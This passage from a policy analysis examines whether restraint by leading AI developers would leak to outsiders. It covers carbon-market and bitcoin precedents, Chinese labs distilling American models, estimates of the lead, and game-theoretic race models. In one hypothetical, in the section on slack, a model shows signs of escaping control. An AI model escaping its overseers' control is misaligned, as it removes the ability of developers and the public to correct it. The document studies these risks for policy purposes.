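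In that summary, between a quarter and a third of the apparent cut in emissions had leaked. The published paper, *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022), estimates about 50 percent. Total emissions still fell, because gas power from outside replaced coal power from inside. If members stop generating 100 units of coal power and outsiders replace all of it with gas power that emits half as much per unit, leakage is 100 percent in electricity but 50 percent in emissions. The published estimate is therefore consistent with most of the lost output having moved.

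This study is hard to interpret because gas was becoming cheap in the same years, which would have favoured gas plants in Pennsylvania with or without the scheme. Fell and Maniloff tried to remove that effect, but the jump between their early and published estimates suggests that the result is sensitive to the method. Maguire and Munasib instead used a weighted combination of other states to estimate what would have happened in member states without the scheme. They found that emissions from coal power fell but total electricity emissions did not, and they saw some evidence of leakage to neighbouring states.

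California tried to prevent leakage by applying its 2013 carbon cap to imported electricity as well. But suppliers in other states can get around such a rule by shuffling their contracts so that California buys the output of their cleaner plants and their other customers get the dirtier power. The suppliers generate the same power as before, so California records a cut in emissions that has not happened.

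Lo Prete and colleagues tested for leakage by comparing coal and gas plants on the western grid with plants on the eastern and Texan grids that had been used similarly in 2009 and 2010. They also simulated the western market. The table shows their results alongside the RGGI estimate and a simulation by the Penn State Center for Energy Law and Policy (2021) of Pennsylvania joining RGGI.

| Policy | Method | Leakage in emissions |
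|---|---|---|
| RGGI | Comparison of real plants | About 50% |
| Pennsylvania joining RGGI | Simulation | 86% |
| California, 2013 | Simulation | 96% |
| California, 2013 | Comparison of real plants | 41% to 218% |
| California, 2016 | Simulation | 83% |
| California, 2016 | Comparison of real plants | 17% to 177% |

The ranges for California include leakage rates above 100 percent, at which the policy would have raised total emissions, but they are too wide to show whether it did. The main weakness is that the comparison plants are on other grids with different weather, demand and fuel supplies, so their output might have changed differently even without a carbon cap.

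### Why electricity leaked more than manufacturing

Electricity is the same whoever generates it, and neighbouring power stations had spare capacity and were already connected to the same customers. Generation could therefore shift without anyone moving a plant or finding a buyer. Maniloff and Fell conclude that carbon policies are especially prone to leakage where the grid crosses the policy's boundary. A French manufacturer's output may be harder to replace, because its customers might want a particular grade of glass or paper and a competitor might need a new factory to supply it.

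This explanation fits the evidence, but the studies do not prove it. Nobody has applied the same method to both industries, and Colmer and colleagues did not calculate a leakage rate. The policies also differed. French firms could cut emissions by cleaning up their equipment and keep producing, whereas a coal plant has few cheap ways to emit less other than running less.

How much activity moves depends partly on spare capacity outside the restricted area. Abito and Knittel (2018) used data from a large American power market to model what happens when a carbon rule covers only part of it. If outside plants are running at their limit, production cannot shift to them, but building new capacity becomes more profitable. New power stations are often cleaner than old ones, so this can benefit the climate. There is no similar reason to expect new AI developers to be safer than established ones.

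### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

The closest precedent in computing is bitcoin mining, in which specialised machines compete to add transactions to a public ledger and earn new bitcoin. China hosted roughly half of the world's mining until its authorities closed it down in May and June 2021. The network's total computing power fell by about half within weeks, but recovered by the end of the year as some miners shipped their machines abroad and companies elsewhere switched on new ones. The United States became the largest host, and Kazakhstan and Russia also gained. Some miners stayed in China and carried on in secret.

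*Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries et al., 2022) combined estimates of miners' locations with the average carbon intensity of electricity in each place. It found that the network's power became dirtier after China's 2021 mining ban, because miners lost cheap hydropower in the south-west of the country and used more gas and coal power elsewhere. If mining elsewhere replaced nearly all of the lost activity using dirtier power, emissions could have ended up higher than before the ban. But the location estimates depend partly on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, and a particular miner's electricity may be much cleaner or dirtier than the local average.

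It is also unclear how much of the growth elsewhere was leakage. The price of bitcoin was high in 2021, and American mining companies were expanding anyway. There is only one bitcoin network, so researchers can't compare it with a similar network that faced no ban.

Leakage is unusually high in bitcoin mining because the network pays out a fixed number of bitcoins however many machines take part. When the Chinese machines shut down, every remaining miner earned more and had an immediate reason to expand. AI has no fixed payout. When one developer holds back, its rivals gain only if its customers or investors switch to them, or if being first is worth more once a competitor has slowed down.

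### Stem-cell research after the American funding limits

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to study other lines. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by tracking American and foreign papers that built on the field's founding discoveries. The comparison field was RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that was also new at the time.

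American stem-cell research fell well short of its expected level in the first few years of the restrictions, then recovered. Scientists at elite American universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery. Researchers seem to have adapted mainly by finding other money and collaborators, which they could do without emigrating.

The study does not provide a leakage rate because it compares the United States with other countries, and a relative US decline could mean that foreign scientists did more or that Americans did less. The comparison also assumes that the two fields would have developed similarly without the restriction. A limit on one source of funding is also much weaker than a ban. Ending government funding for frontier AI would barely affect companies that raise their money privately.

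### What could move in frontier AI

These cases suggest that activity moves easily when its equipment is portable or already in place elsewhere, when buyers see little difference between suppliers, and when another jurisdiction will accept it. Only some of the inputs to frontier AI move easily.

Like mining machines, chips are small and valuable enough to ship. But mining machines work independently, so a miner can run a container of them wherever power is cheap. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips connected by very fast links in buildings designed to cool them. A developer can therefore leave a country quickly only if an existing data centre elsewhere has room to rent. While advanced chips are scarce and those in countries outside the agreement are fully used, little training can move in the first months. Abito and Knittel's result suggests that the larger risk comes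 later, as the shortage makes it profitable to build data centres in those countries.

That construction is slowed by the need for electricity, since a large data centre can need as much power as a city, and new generating plants and grid connections often take years. A host country may also reverse its policy. Kazakhstan welcomed many miners after China's ban, then cut off their power during shortages the following winter. Governments that control chip exports can also restrict a potential host's access to chips.

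Leakage of expertise is hard to prevent because staff can change employers faster than a company can build a data centre, and the stem-cell case suggests that some can contribute to work abroad without moving. But engineers are much less productive without access to many chips, so chip controls also limit what departing staff can do. Visa rules, family and security restrictions make moving from the United States to China far harder than moving between American labs.

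Capital moves most easily, but only to developers that can accept it. An American investor can switch from one American lab to another in a day. But since January 2025, US rules have prohibited many American investments in advanced Chinese AI or required investors to notify the government of them. Money that leaves a restrained company may also go into products or another industry, where it adds nothing to frontier development elsewhere.

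Customers resemble electricity buyers in some respects, since many can switch models with little work. A rule could stop them from switching to outsiders' models by covering every model sold in the members' market, whoever made it. But a foreign developer might get around that by selling members a model that meets their rules while continuing to train a more dangerous one at home, just as power companies sent California their clean electricity and sold the rest elsewhere. To prevent this, the rule would have to depend on how the developer behaves everywhere, not only on the model it sells to members.

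Frontier training looks much less mobile than bitcoin mining over a few months. This is less certain over several years, because non-members can add data centres and power. None of the measured rates applies directly to AI. The European result is most relevant to rules that members can meet by making their work safer, while the electricity results are most relevant to rules that make members do less of that work.

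### Threats to leave and actual moves

AI companies have threatened to leave a jurisdiction more often than they have left one. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI law but would stop operating there if it could not. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. The law now imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI still sells its products in Europe. Companies that dislike a proposed rule also have reason to exaggerate how easily they could move.

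No leading developer appears to have moved its headquarters or main training work to another country to escape a safety rule. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence of how developers would respond to stricter rules. California's law mainly requires transparency and reporting, so avoiding it would hardly justify the cost of moving, and leaving the state would not necessarily exempt a company from it.

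Restrictions on chips and investment have moved more activity. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that American controls kept out of China. This suggests that developers will accept considerable inconvenience to get around restrictions on their access to computing power.

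Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. It had taken American investment while the US government was restricting such deals, and a base in Singapore made it easier to work with American investors and suppliers. But Manus built its product largely on other companies' models. A business like that mainly has to move people and contracts, whereas a frontier developer would also need a great deal of computing power wherever it went.

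## Whether slower leaders also slow the developers behind them

An outsider that can't take over members' work may still lose something when members slow down, because it learns from them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat. The skier may sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and has to slow down when the boat does. If the comparison holds, an American slowdown would cause negative leakage by slowing Chinese developers too.

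### How followers catch up cheaply

Distillation is the best-documented way to follow a leader quickly. As 80,000 Hours describes it, a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This is cheap because the follower copies the results of the leader's trial and error without paying for the failed attempts. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6 percent to 45.8 percent.

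Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that American servers generate this data, which leaves the Chinese developer's own chips free for other uses. Once that developer has used the data to improve its model, other Chinese developers can distil from that model.

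Followers also use what leaders publish. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Followers can also make progress with only partial information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs.

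Training material gets cheaper with time. Frontier labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on. ChinaTalk explains that sellers often offer the same material more widely a few months later, at a much lower price. A lab that waits can get similar results and spend the savings elsewhere.

Theft is harder to measure. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would avoid the whole cost of training it. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company and suspect that other breaches have gone undetected.

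Finally, a leader can help its rivals just by showing that something is possible. Researchers had long speculated that models would do better if they used more computing power to reason before answering. OpenAI showed that this worked when it released o1 in September 2024. It disclosed little about its methods, but DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes an unnamed source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

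*Spill or leak?* (Gerlagh and Kuik, 2014) describes a similar effect in climate economics. When energy-saving technology spreads between countries in its model of trade and carbon emissions, leakage can become negative, meaning that emissions cuts in some countries also lower emissions elsewhere. In AI, the knowledge that spreads from the leaders instead helps outsiders to develop more, so restraint by the leaders would reduce outsiders' development by giving them less to learn from.

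### How far behind Chinese labs are

ChinaTalk's analysis of an American slowdown starts from an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmark scores.

Individual scores on the index are uncertain too. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, with an uncertainty range of 141.0 to 147.2. OpenAI's o3-mini reached the bottom of that range by January 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 reached the top by July. On that evidence, DeepSeek's model could have been five to ten months behind.

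More recent estimates differ. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that new chip controls and barriers to distillation could widen the gap to nine months. Stanford University's AI Index reported a performance gap of only 2.7 percent in the spring, according to The Next Web (2026). The index compares scores rather than dates, so its figure is compatible with a gap of several months.

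All the estimates in months measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. China could take longer than that to match today's American models if its labs are losing access to chips. ChinaTalk also thinks release dates understate the gap, because American labs often keep their best models private for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to its estimate.

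### How much of the gap copying closes

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation erases about 6.5 of the 13 months of lead that the top American labs should get from their 16-fold advantage in compute. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch measured.

80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, because each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months of lead and distillation is worth two doublings.

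These figures depend heavily on the compute ratio. According to Just Security, the Federal Reserve estimated in October 2025 that the United States had 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent, a ratio of 5.3 to one. At 3.25 months per doubling, that implies a lead of about eight months, which would leave little for distillation to explain. The ratio between labs is probably a better guide to who can train frontier models, since national totals include chips used for other work. China's total is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 equivalents, with a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's compute. At the same rate per doubling, the difference between the low and high estimates changes the implied lead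 by almost three months.

The 6.5 months for distillation is also a rough estimate. The Institute for Progress based it partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and ChinaTalk calls such evidence useful but scarce. Epoch looked at some of the same experiments and found that the savings in computing power varied enormously between tests. It tentatively concluded that distillation might make a lab several times more efficient, but doubted that it could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power.

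ChinaTalk suspects that fast-following saves Chinese labs more than 6.5 months in total, since distillation is only one part of it. This is hard to reconcile with its view that the true gap is about nine months. Together, the two estimates imply that Chinese labs would be at least 15.5 months behind without fast-following, which is more than the 13 months predicted from compute. Either American labs have other advantages, such as better researchers, or one of the estimates is wrong.

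### Limits on computing power

ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow down. In the first, the United States limits what labs can use, for example by capping their compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. Halving the top American labs' compute would cut the lead that compute gives them from 13 months to 9.75.

The effect on the actual lead depends on whether distillation closes a fixed number of months or a fixed share of the gap. If it still closes 6.5 months, the actual lead falls from 6.5 months to 3.25. If it closes half the gap, the lead falls only to about 4.9 months, because Chinese labs have less to copy and end up 1.6 months behind their old schedule. Their development slows by half as much as the Americans' does, which is a leakage rate of negative 50 percent.

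Whether the gains from distillation are fixed or proportional matters more for a deeper cut. If American labs gave up three quarters of their compute, they would keep a fourfold advantage, worth 6.5 months. Fixed gains would eliminate that lead, while proportional gains would leave 3.25 months.

The American lead would also shrink more if the limit held American compute fixed while Chinese compute grew. Chinese labs would gain another 3.25 months each time they doubled their compute, though they would find doubling hard in the near term with domestic chips alone. Feith, in work published by the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

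Past scaling may also be a poor guide once AI does much of the research. Epoch expects frontier companies to be able to run more of the best AI systems to speed up their own work, which could widen the gap even if the compute ratio stayed the same. Halving their compute could then set them back more than 3.25 months. Under a ban on automated research, they would lose that advantage altogether, and the compute figures don't measure that loss.

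### Delays in release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American labs keep building at full speed but spend longer testing each new model before releasing it. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the labs. But Chinese labs cannot distil a model they cannot use, so they may slow down even though the American labs have not.

The table shows how the results depend on Chinese labs' reliance on American models. It assumes the gap starts at 6.5 months and that American labs had been releasing models as soon as they finished them. The public gap compares only released models, while the true gap also includes unreleased American models.

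| How far Chinese labs slip for each month's delay in the models they learn from | Lead if US labs halve their compute | True gap if US labs delay release by six months | Public gap after the same delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.25 months | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Half a month | 4.9 months | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| A full month | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |

A limit on compute narrows the true gap unless Chinese labs depend entirely on American models. A release delay leaves the true gap unchanged if they don't depend on American models at all, and widens it otherwise. In the middle case, the delay shrinks the public gap by three months but widens the true gap by three. Anyone who judged the delay by public rankings would wrongly conclude that it had helped China catch up.

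American labs could also combine compute cuts with delayed releases, as ChinaTalk suggests. In the middle case, halving their compute and delaying release by six months would leave a true gap of about 7.9 months, slightly more than at the start. Labs would have extra time for safety work both before and after training.

But a release delay could narrow the true gap if American labs needed the lost revenue to buy chips, or learned a lot from their users. A delay also does little to prevent theft, since a spy can steal a model before its release. Employees who change jobs or talk about their work can still reveal how the labs built it.

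Neither kind of restraint would slow Chinese labs immediately. A lab that is six months behind can keep learning from the six months' worth of American models it has not yet matched, so a short American delay might end before it had much effect in China.

### Who has to slow down

If Anthropic alone holds back its models, Chinese labs can distil from OpenAI's or Google's instead. Those models may be worse for some purposes, but American labs are so close in capability that the loss would be small. Anthropic's training delay is therefore unlikely to slow Chinese labs much. Negative leakage from distillation requires every frontier developer to slow down, which is much easier to achieve with a national law than with one company's promise.

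The effect should be weaker between American labs. Hindustan Times notes that developers at the frontier have no models more advanced than their own to distil. They can still copy one another's ideas, but a lab that already trains comparable models gains less from seeing a rival's. A lab that slows down alone can expect its domestic rivals to gain on it by nearly the full length of its delay.

### How much progress is China's own

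The main objection is that Chinese labs depend less on American models than the water-skier comparison suggests. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that distillation does not fully explain their progress, because it can improve a model only so much. He pointed to original work that American researchers recognise. DeepSeek designed a way to reduce the computing power and memory its models need, and other Chinese labs have adopted it. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, developed a design that can process up to a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) at once at much lower cost. Chan says several things together allow China to stay close behind, including efficiency, smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation.

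US government agencies take a different view. Their advisory, described in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, calls distillation the "critical core" of Chinese developers' strategy and names six companies that practise it. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot denies that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design. Moonshot has an obvious interest in denying it, and the agencies have an interest in justifying restrictions. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines what three Chinese labs did with Anthropic's models and concludes that the effect was very mixed. It says most distillation is the fairly harmless use of a model to clean up existing data.

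*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that Chinese models have stayed consistently a few months behind because their developers repeatedly distil the latest American models. It argues that independent innovation would not produce such a regular lag. But a steady gap in compute would also produce a steady gap in capability, and Epoch's tentative explanation for the lag is that the overall compute ratio has not changed much. The steady lag is therefore consistent with Chinese developers relying on American models either heavily or very little.

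Laboratory evidence shows that distillation works but has limits. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for R1 itself. Epoch adds that a follower probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well in many settings. It also warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. If so, Chinese labs are further behind, and distillation has helped them less, than their benchmark scores suggest.

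Knowledge also flows in both directions. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1, and large American labs read the papers that Chinese labs publish. If a slowdown led Chinese developers to publish less, American labs would lose useful research too. Epoch doubts that copying ideas, as distinct from distilling models, helps labs with little compute much more than it helps the leaders. This suggests that any negative leakage would come mostly from distillation.

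### What happens if distillation stops working

American labs have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to spot attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Both companies are describing their own products, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the barriers.

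Some ways to copy leading models already exist. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a programmer who uses an AI agent has to see the changes it makes to files and the tests it runs. Chinese labs can learn from those actions without the hidden reasoning, and can check the code by running it. In ChinaTalk's opinion, coding is also where these labs have copied the most.

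If the barriers hold, they should widen the American lead, but they would also weaken the case for negative leakage. Chinese labs that can no longer distil American models lose little more when Americans release fewer of them. In the table, the barriers increase the starting gap and move Chinese labs towards the top row. Members would then have a larger lead to use for safety, but halving their compute would shrink that lead by closer to the full 3.25 months. A country cannot count the same 6.5 months both as a gain from blocking distillation and as a gain from slowing down.

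Recent delays at Chinese labs do not show how much barriers to distillation matter, because the United States has also restricted chips. Zhipu expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model is behind schedule, and a source told Reuters that new limits on overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. VOA quotes Chan as saying that barriers to distillation mainly affect the later stages of training, and therefore the smaller updates between major releases, while limits on overseas computing power affect the large training runs behind flagship models more.

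Those limits could offset part of the lead that American labs would lose by slowing down. The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its compute by renting access to chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If Chinese labs lost a quarter of their compute, the American lead would grow by a little over a month, using the earlier conversion. The chip controls would cause this whether or not American labs slowed down, so it wouldn't be negative leakage. Chan also warns that export controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry, and expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but not stop it in the long run.

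Some Chinese companies are trying to become less dependent anyway. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told its AI division this year not to distil other companies' models. According to the Chinese technology outlet LatePost, he said distillation could help the company keep narrowing the gap but would make it difficult to overtake the leaders. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, but the company has other income and can wait.

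During a long American slowdown, other labs would have less to copy as they caught up, and any that wanted to go further would have to innovate for themselves. How Chinese labs behaved while catching up is therefore weak evidence of what they would do after reaching the frontier. Negative leakage is most plausible during a slowdown that covers all the leading American labs and ends before Chinese labs catch up.

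## Whether a narrower lead makes a race more dangerous

Even if Chinese labs slow down somewhat when American ones do, members of a partial agreement will probably lose part of their lead. Opponents of such agreements often argue that a narrower lead makes the race more dangerous, whoever wins it. If so, restraint could raise p(member) and p(outsider) as well as lowering q.

A narrower lead might make a race more dangerous in two ways. Rivals who are close together may cut more corners, since saving a few weeks on testing could decide who comes first. The leader may also have too little time to spare to stop and deal with a danger, even if it wants to be careful. Corner-cutting can go on throughout a race, while the lack of time matters only when such a danger appears.

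The value of slack depends on how much time the leader needs. Suppose a model shows signs of escaping control, and fixing the problem is equally likely to take any length of time up to 12 months. A nine-month lead is then long enough in 75 percent of cases and a three-month lead in 25 percent. If the fix takes two weeks or five years, the difference between the leads doesn't matter, because both are long enough in the first case and too short in the second. Lifland expects safety to require many years, so on his view losing six months of lead makes little difference to the value of slack. The loss matters more on Shulman's view, because he thinks a few extra months at the critical stage could be very valuable.

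### A race in which the best score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of corner-cutting in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

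Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity between the two teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain if it alone changed its safety level.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. At 0.4, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to overtake, which would give it slightly less than a 0.2 chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 0.4 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.2. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the follower would gain by overtaking.

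In general, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

In this model, a narrower lead makes disaster more likely unless the lead is still at least as large as the enmity. The leader wins in every case, so all the extra risk comes from the leader taking less care.

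This supports the opponents' claim about restraint that lowers members' capability without making their work safer. At an enmity of 1, a pause that cut the lead from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 70 percent. To bring that back to 50 percent, safety methods developed during the pause would have to prevent about 29 percent of the disasters that would otherwise happen, assuming the teams took the same precautions as before.

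But an agreement can also end a race among its members that is closer than their race with outsiders. Suppose the leading American lab is ahead of another American lab by 0.1 and ahead of a Chinese lab by 0.5, with an enmity of 1 throughout. The American rival limits how careful the leader can be, so the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If a law stopped the American labs from undercutting each other, only the Chinese lab would limit the leader's caution, and the chance of disaster would fall to 50 percent. Even if the law also reduced the leader's advantage over the Chinese lab by 0.2, the chance of disaster would be 70 percent, which is still lower than without the law.

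That conclusion depends on how bitter the members' rivalry is. If enmity between the American labs were only 0.2, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.5 without a law. Losing 0.2 of its advantage over China would then raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 70 percent.

### Skill, information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities vary at random between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum makes capability matter more, because skipping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1.

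| What the teams know | Maximum capability of 1 | Maximum capability of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Risk falls as skill matters more, because a team gains less by taking chances. Knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the risk when skill matters a lot, because the leader then takes risks whenever its rival is close. If teams know only their own capabilities, only the weak ones take risks, and they seldom win. But when enmity is low, knowing rivals' capabilities can reduce the risk. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they know everyone's.

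Additional teams usually make the race more dangerous. If everyone's capability is known, enmity is 1, and the maximum capability is 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent, mainly because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone. An exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because more teams then make a weak winner less likely.

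### Races that depend partly on luck

In the 2013 model, a team with the slightest advantage is certain to win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) treats this as extreme, because luck and the choice of research approach also matter. In the published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the trailing team sometimes wins. A race is more decisive when a small lead in performance gives a larger chance of victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 73 percent at 10 and almost 100 percent at 100.

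More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win the race. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but may drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are less risky when states know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, except when the race is highly decisive.

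They expect high decisiveness when a new technology extends an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers still have to find an approach that works. Losing a little of the lead could matter a good deal if powerful AI comes from training larger versions of today's models, but would matter less if it depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

Uncertainty about a rival can have the same effect as a close race. The American physicists who built the atomic bomb worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States favoured speed partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

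The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues allow the loser's precautions to affect the risk too, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as that effect grows. Losers tend to be weaker teams that have taken fewer precautions, and each team has a reason to leave safety to the others. If an outsider's AI can cause a catastrophe after a member has won, the member's lead gives less protection.

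### When a close race is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a race can be safer when the rivals are evenly matched. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and in each period a state can wait or deploy a version of it. The most capable version a state knows how to build is also the most dangerous, while a version one step below is safer because it is better understood.

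In one example, each deployment has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster if it uses the most capable version and a 1 percent chance if it uses the safer one. A follower that deploys before catching up must accept the 11 percent risk, but once it has caught up, it can deploy something equally capable at a 1 percent risk.

Stafford and colleagues find that the follower gambles on its less advanced version only if it strongly dislikes losing and that version has a good chance of success. When it would otherwise gamble, its catching up reduces risk. If either condition fails, it waits until it has caught up, and a clear lead is safer than a tie. Risk is often lowest when the follower is so far behind that it has almost no chance of winning. The follower is most dangerous when it is losing but still capable, and the leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the follower causes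 a disaster.

The same model gives some reason to doubt the safety gains from a pause. In an example with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys its riskiest version if each deployment has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing disaster, but both deploy it whenever they can if the chance is below about 17 percent. Safety research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further safety improvements do eventually reduce the overall risk, and they do so sooner when enmity is high.

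### What patent races add

Economists studied how a lead affects effort long before anyone modelled AI races. Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed in 1985 that if progress is predictable, a follower may give up once it is far enough behind, which lets the leader relax. In a 1987 model where progress depends partly on chance, they found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro found similarly that year that in a two-stage race, the leader spends more on research than the follower, and both spend more if the follower catches up.

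These results support the earlier suggestion that a pause could cause leakage by making first place look attainable, at least if outsiders have spare chips and staff. However, competitors can try harder without taking less care. Stafford and colleagues point out that in much of the patent-race literature, the loss to society comes from laggards' spending on research that wins nothing. An AI lab could respond to a close rival by renting more chips and still test its models properly. The extra effort prompted by a close race adds danger only if speed comes at the expense of safety.

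### When states would choose to stop

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve two states' own interests. In their model, each state chooses once whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. If the states are equally matched, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 82 percent.

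A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss between bitter rivals is worth 0. Catastrophe can have any negative value, so unlike in the 2013 model, it can be much worse than losing. The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to bitter rivals who are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible.

| Leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice | Catastrophe costs twice the value of a safe win | Catastrophe costs five times the value of a safe win |
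|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| 73% | Both race | Both pause |
| 88% | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway, and the follower less willing, because it gains more by racing. If the loss from a catastrophe is only twice the value of the prize, even a moderate lead makes a mutual pause unstable. If the loss is five times the value of the prize, a lead makes the pause more secure, because the leader would pause whatever the follower did, and the follower would then do best to pause too.

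Roussel and colleagues stress that racing is most tempting when rivals are nearly even. In this setting, two evenly matched rivals are certain to race only if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of the prize. That threshold falls to 0.8 if the loser still gets 30 percent of the value of a safe win.

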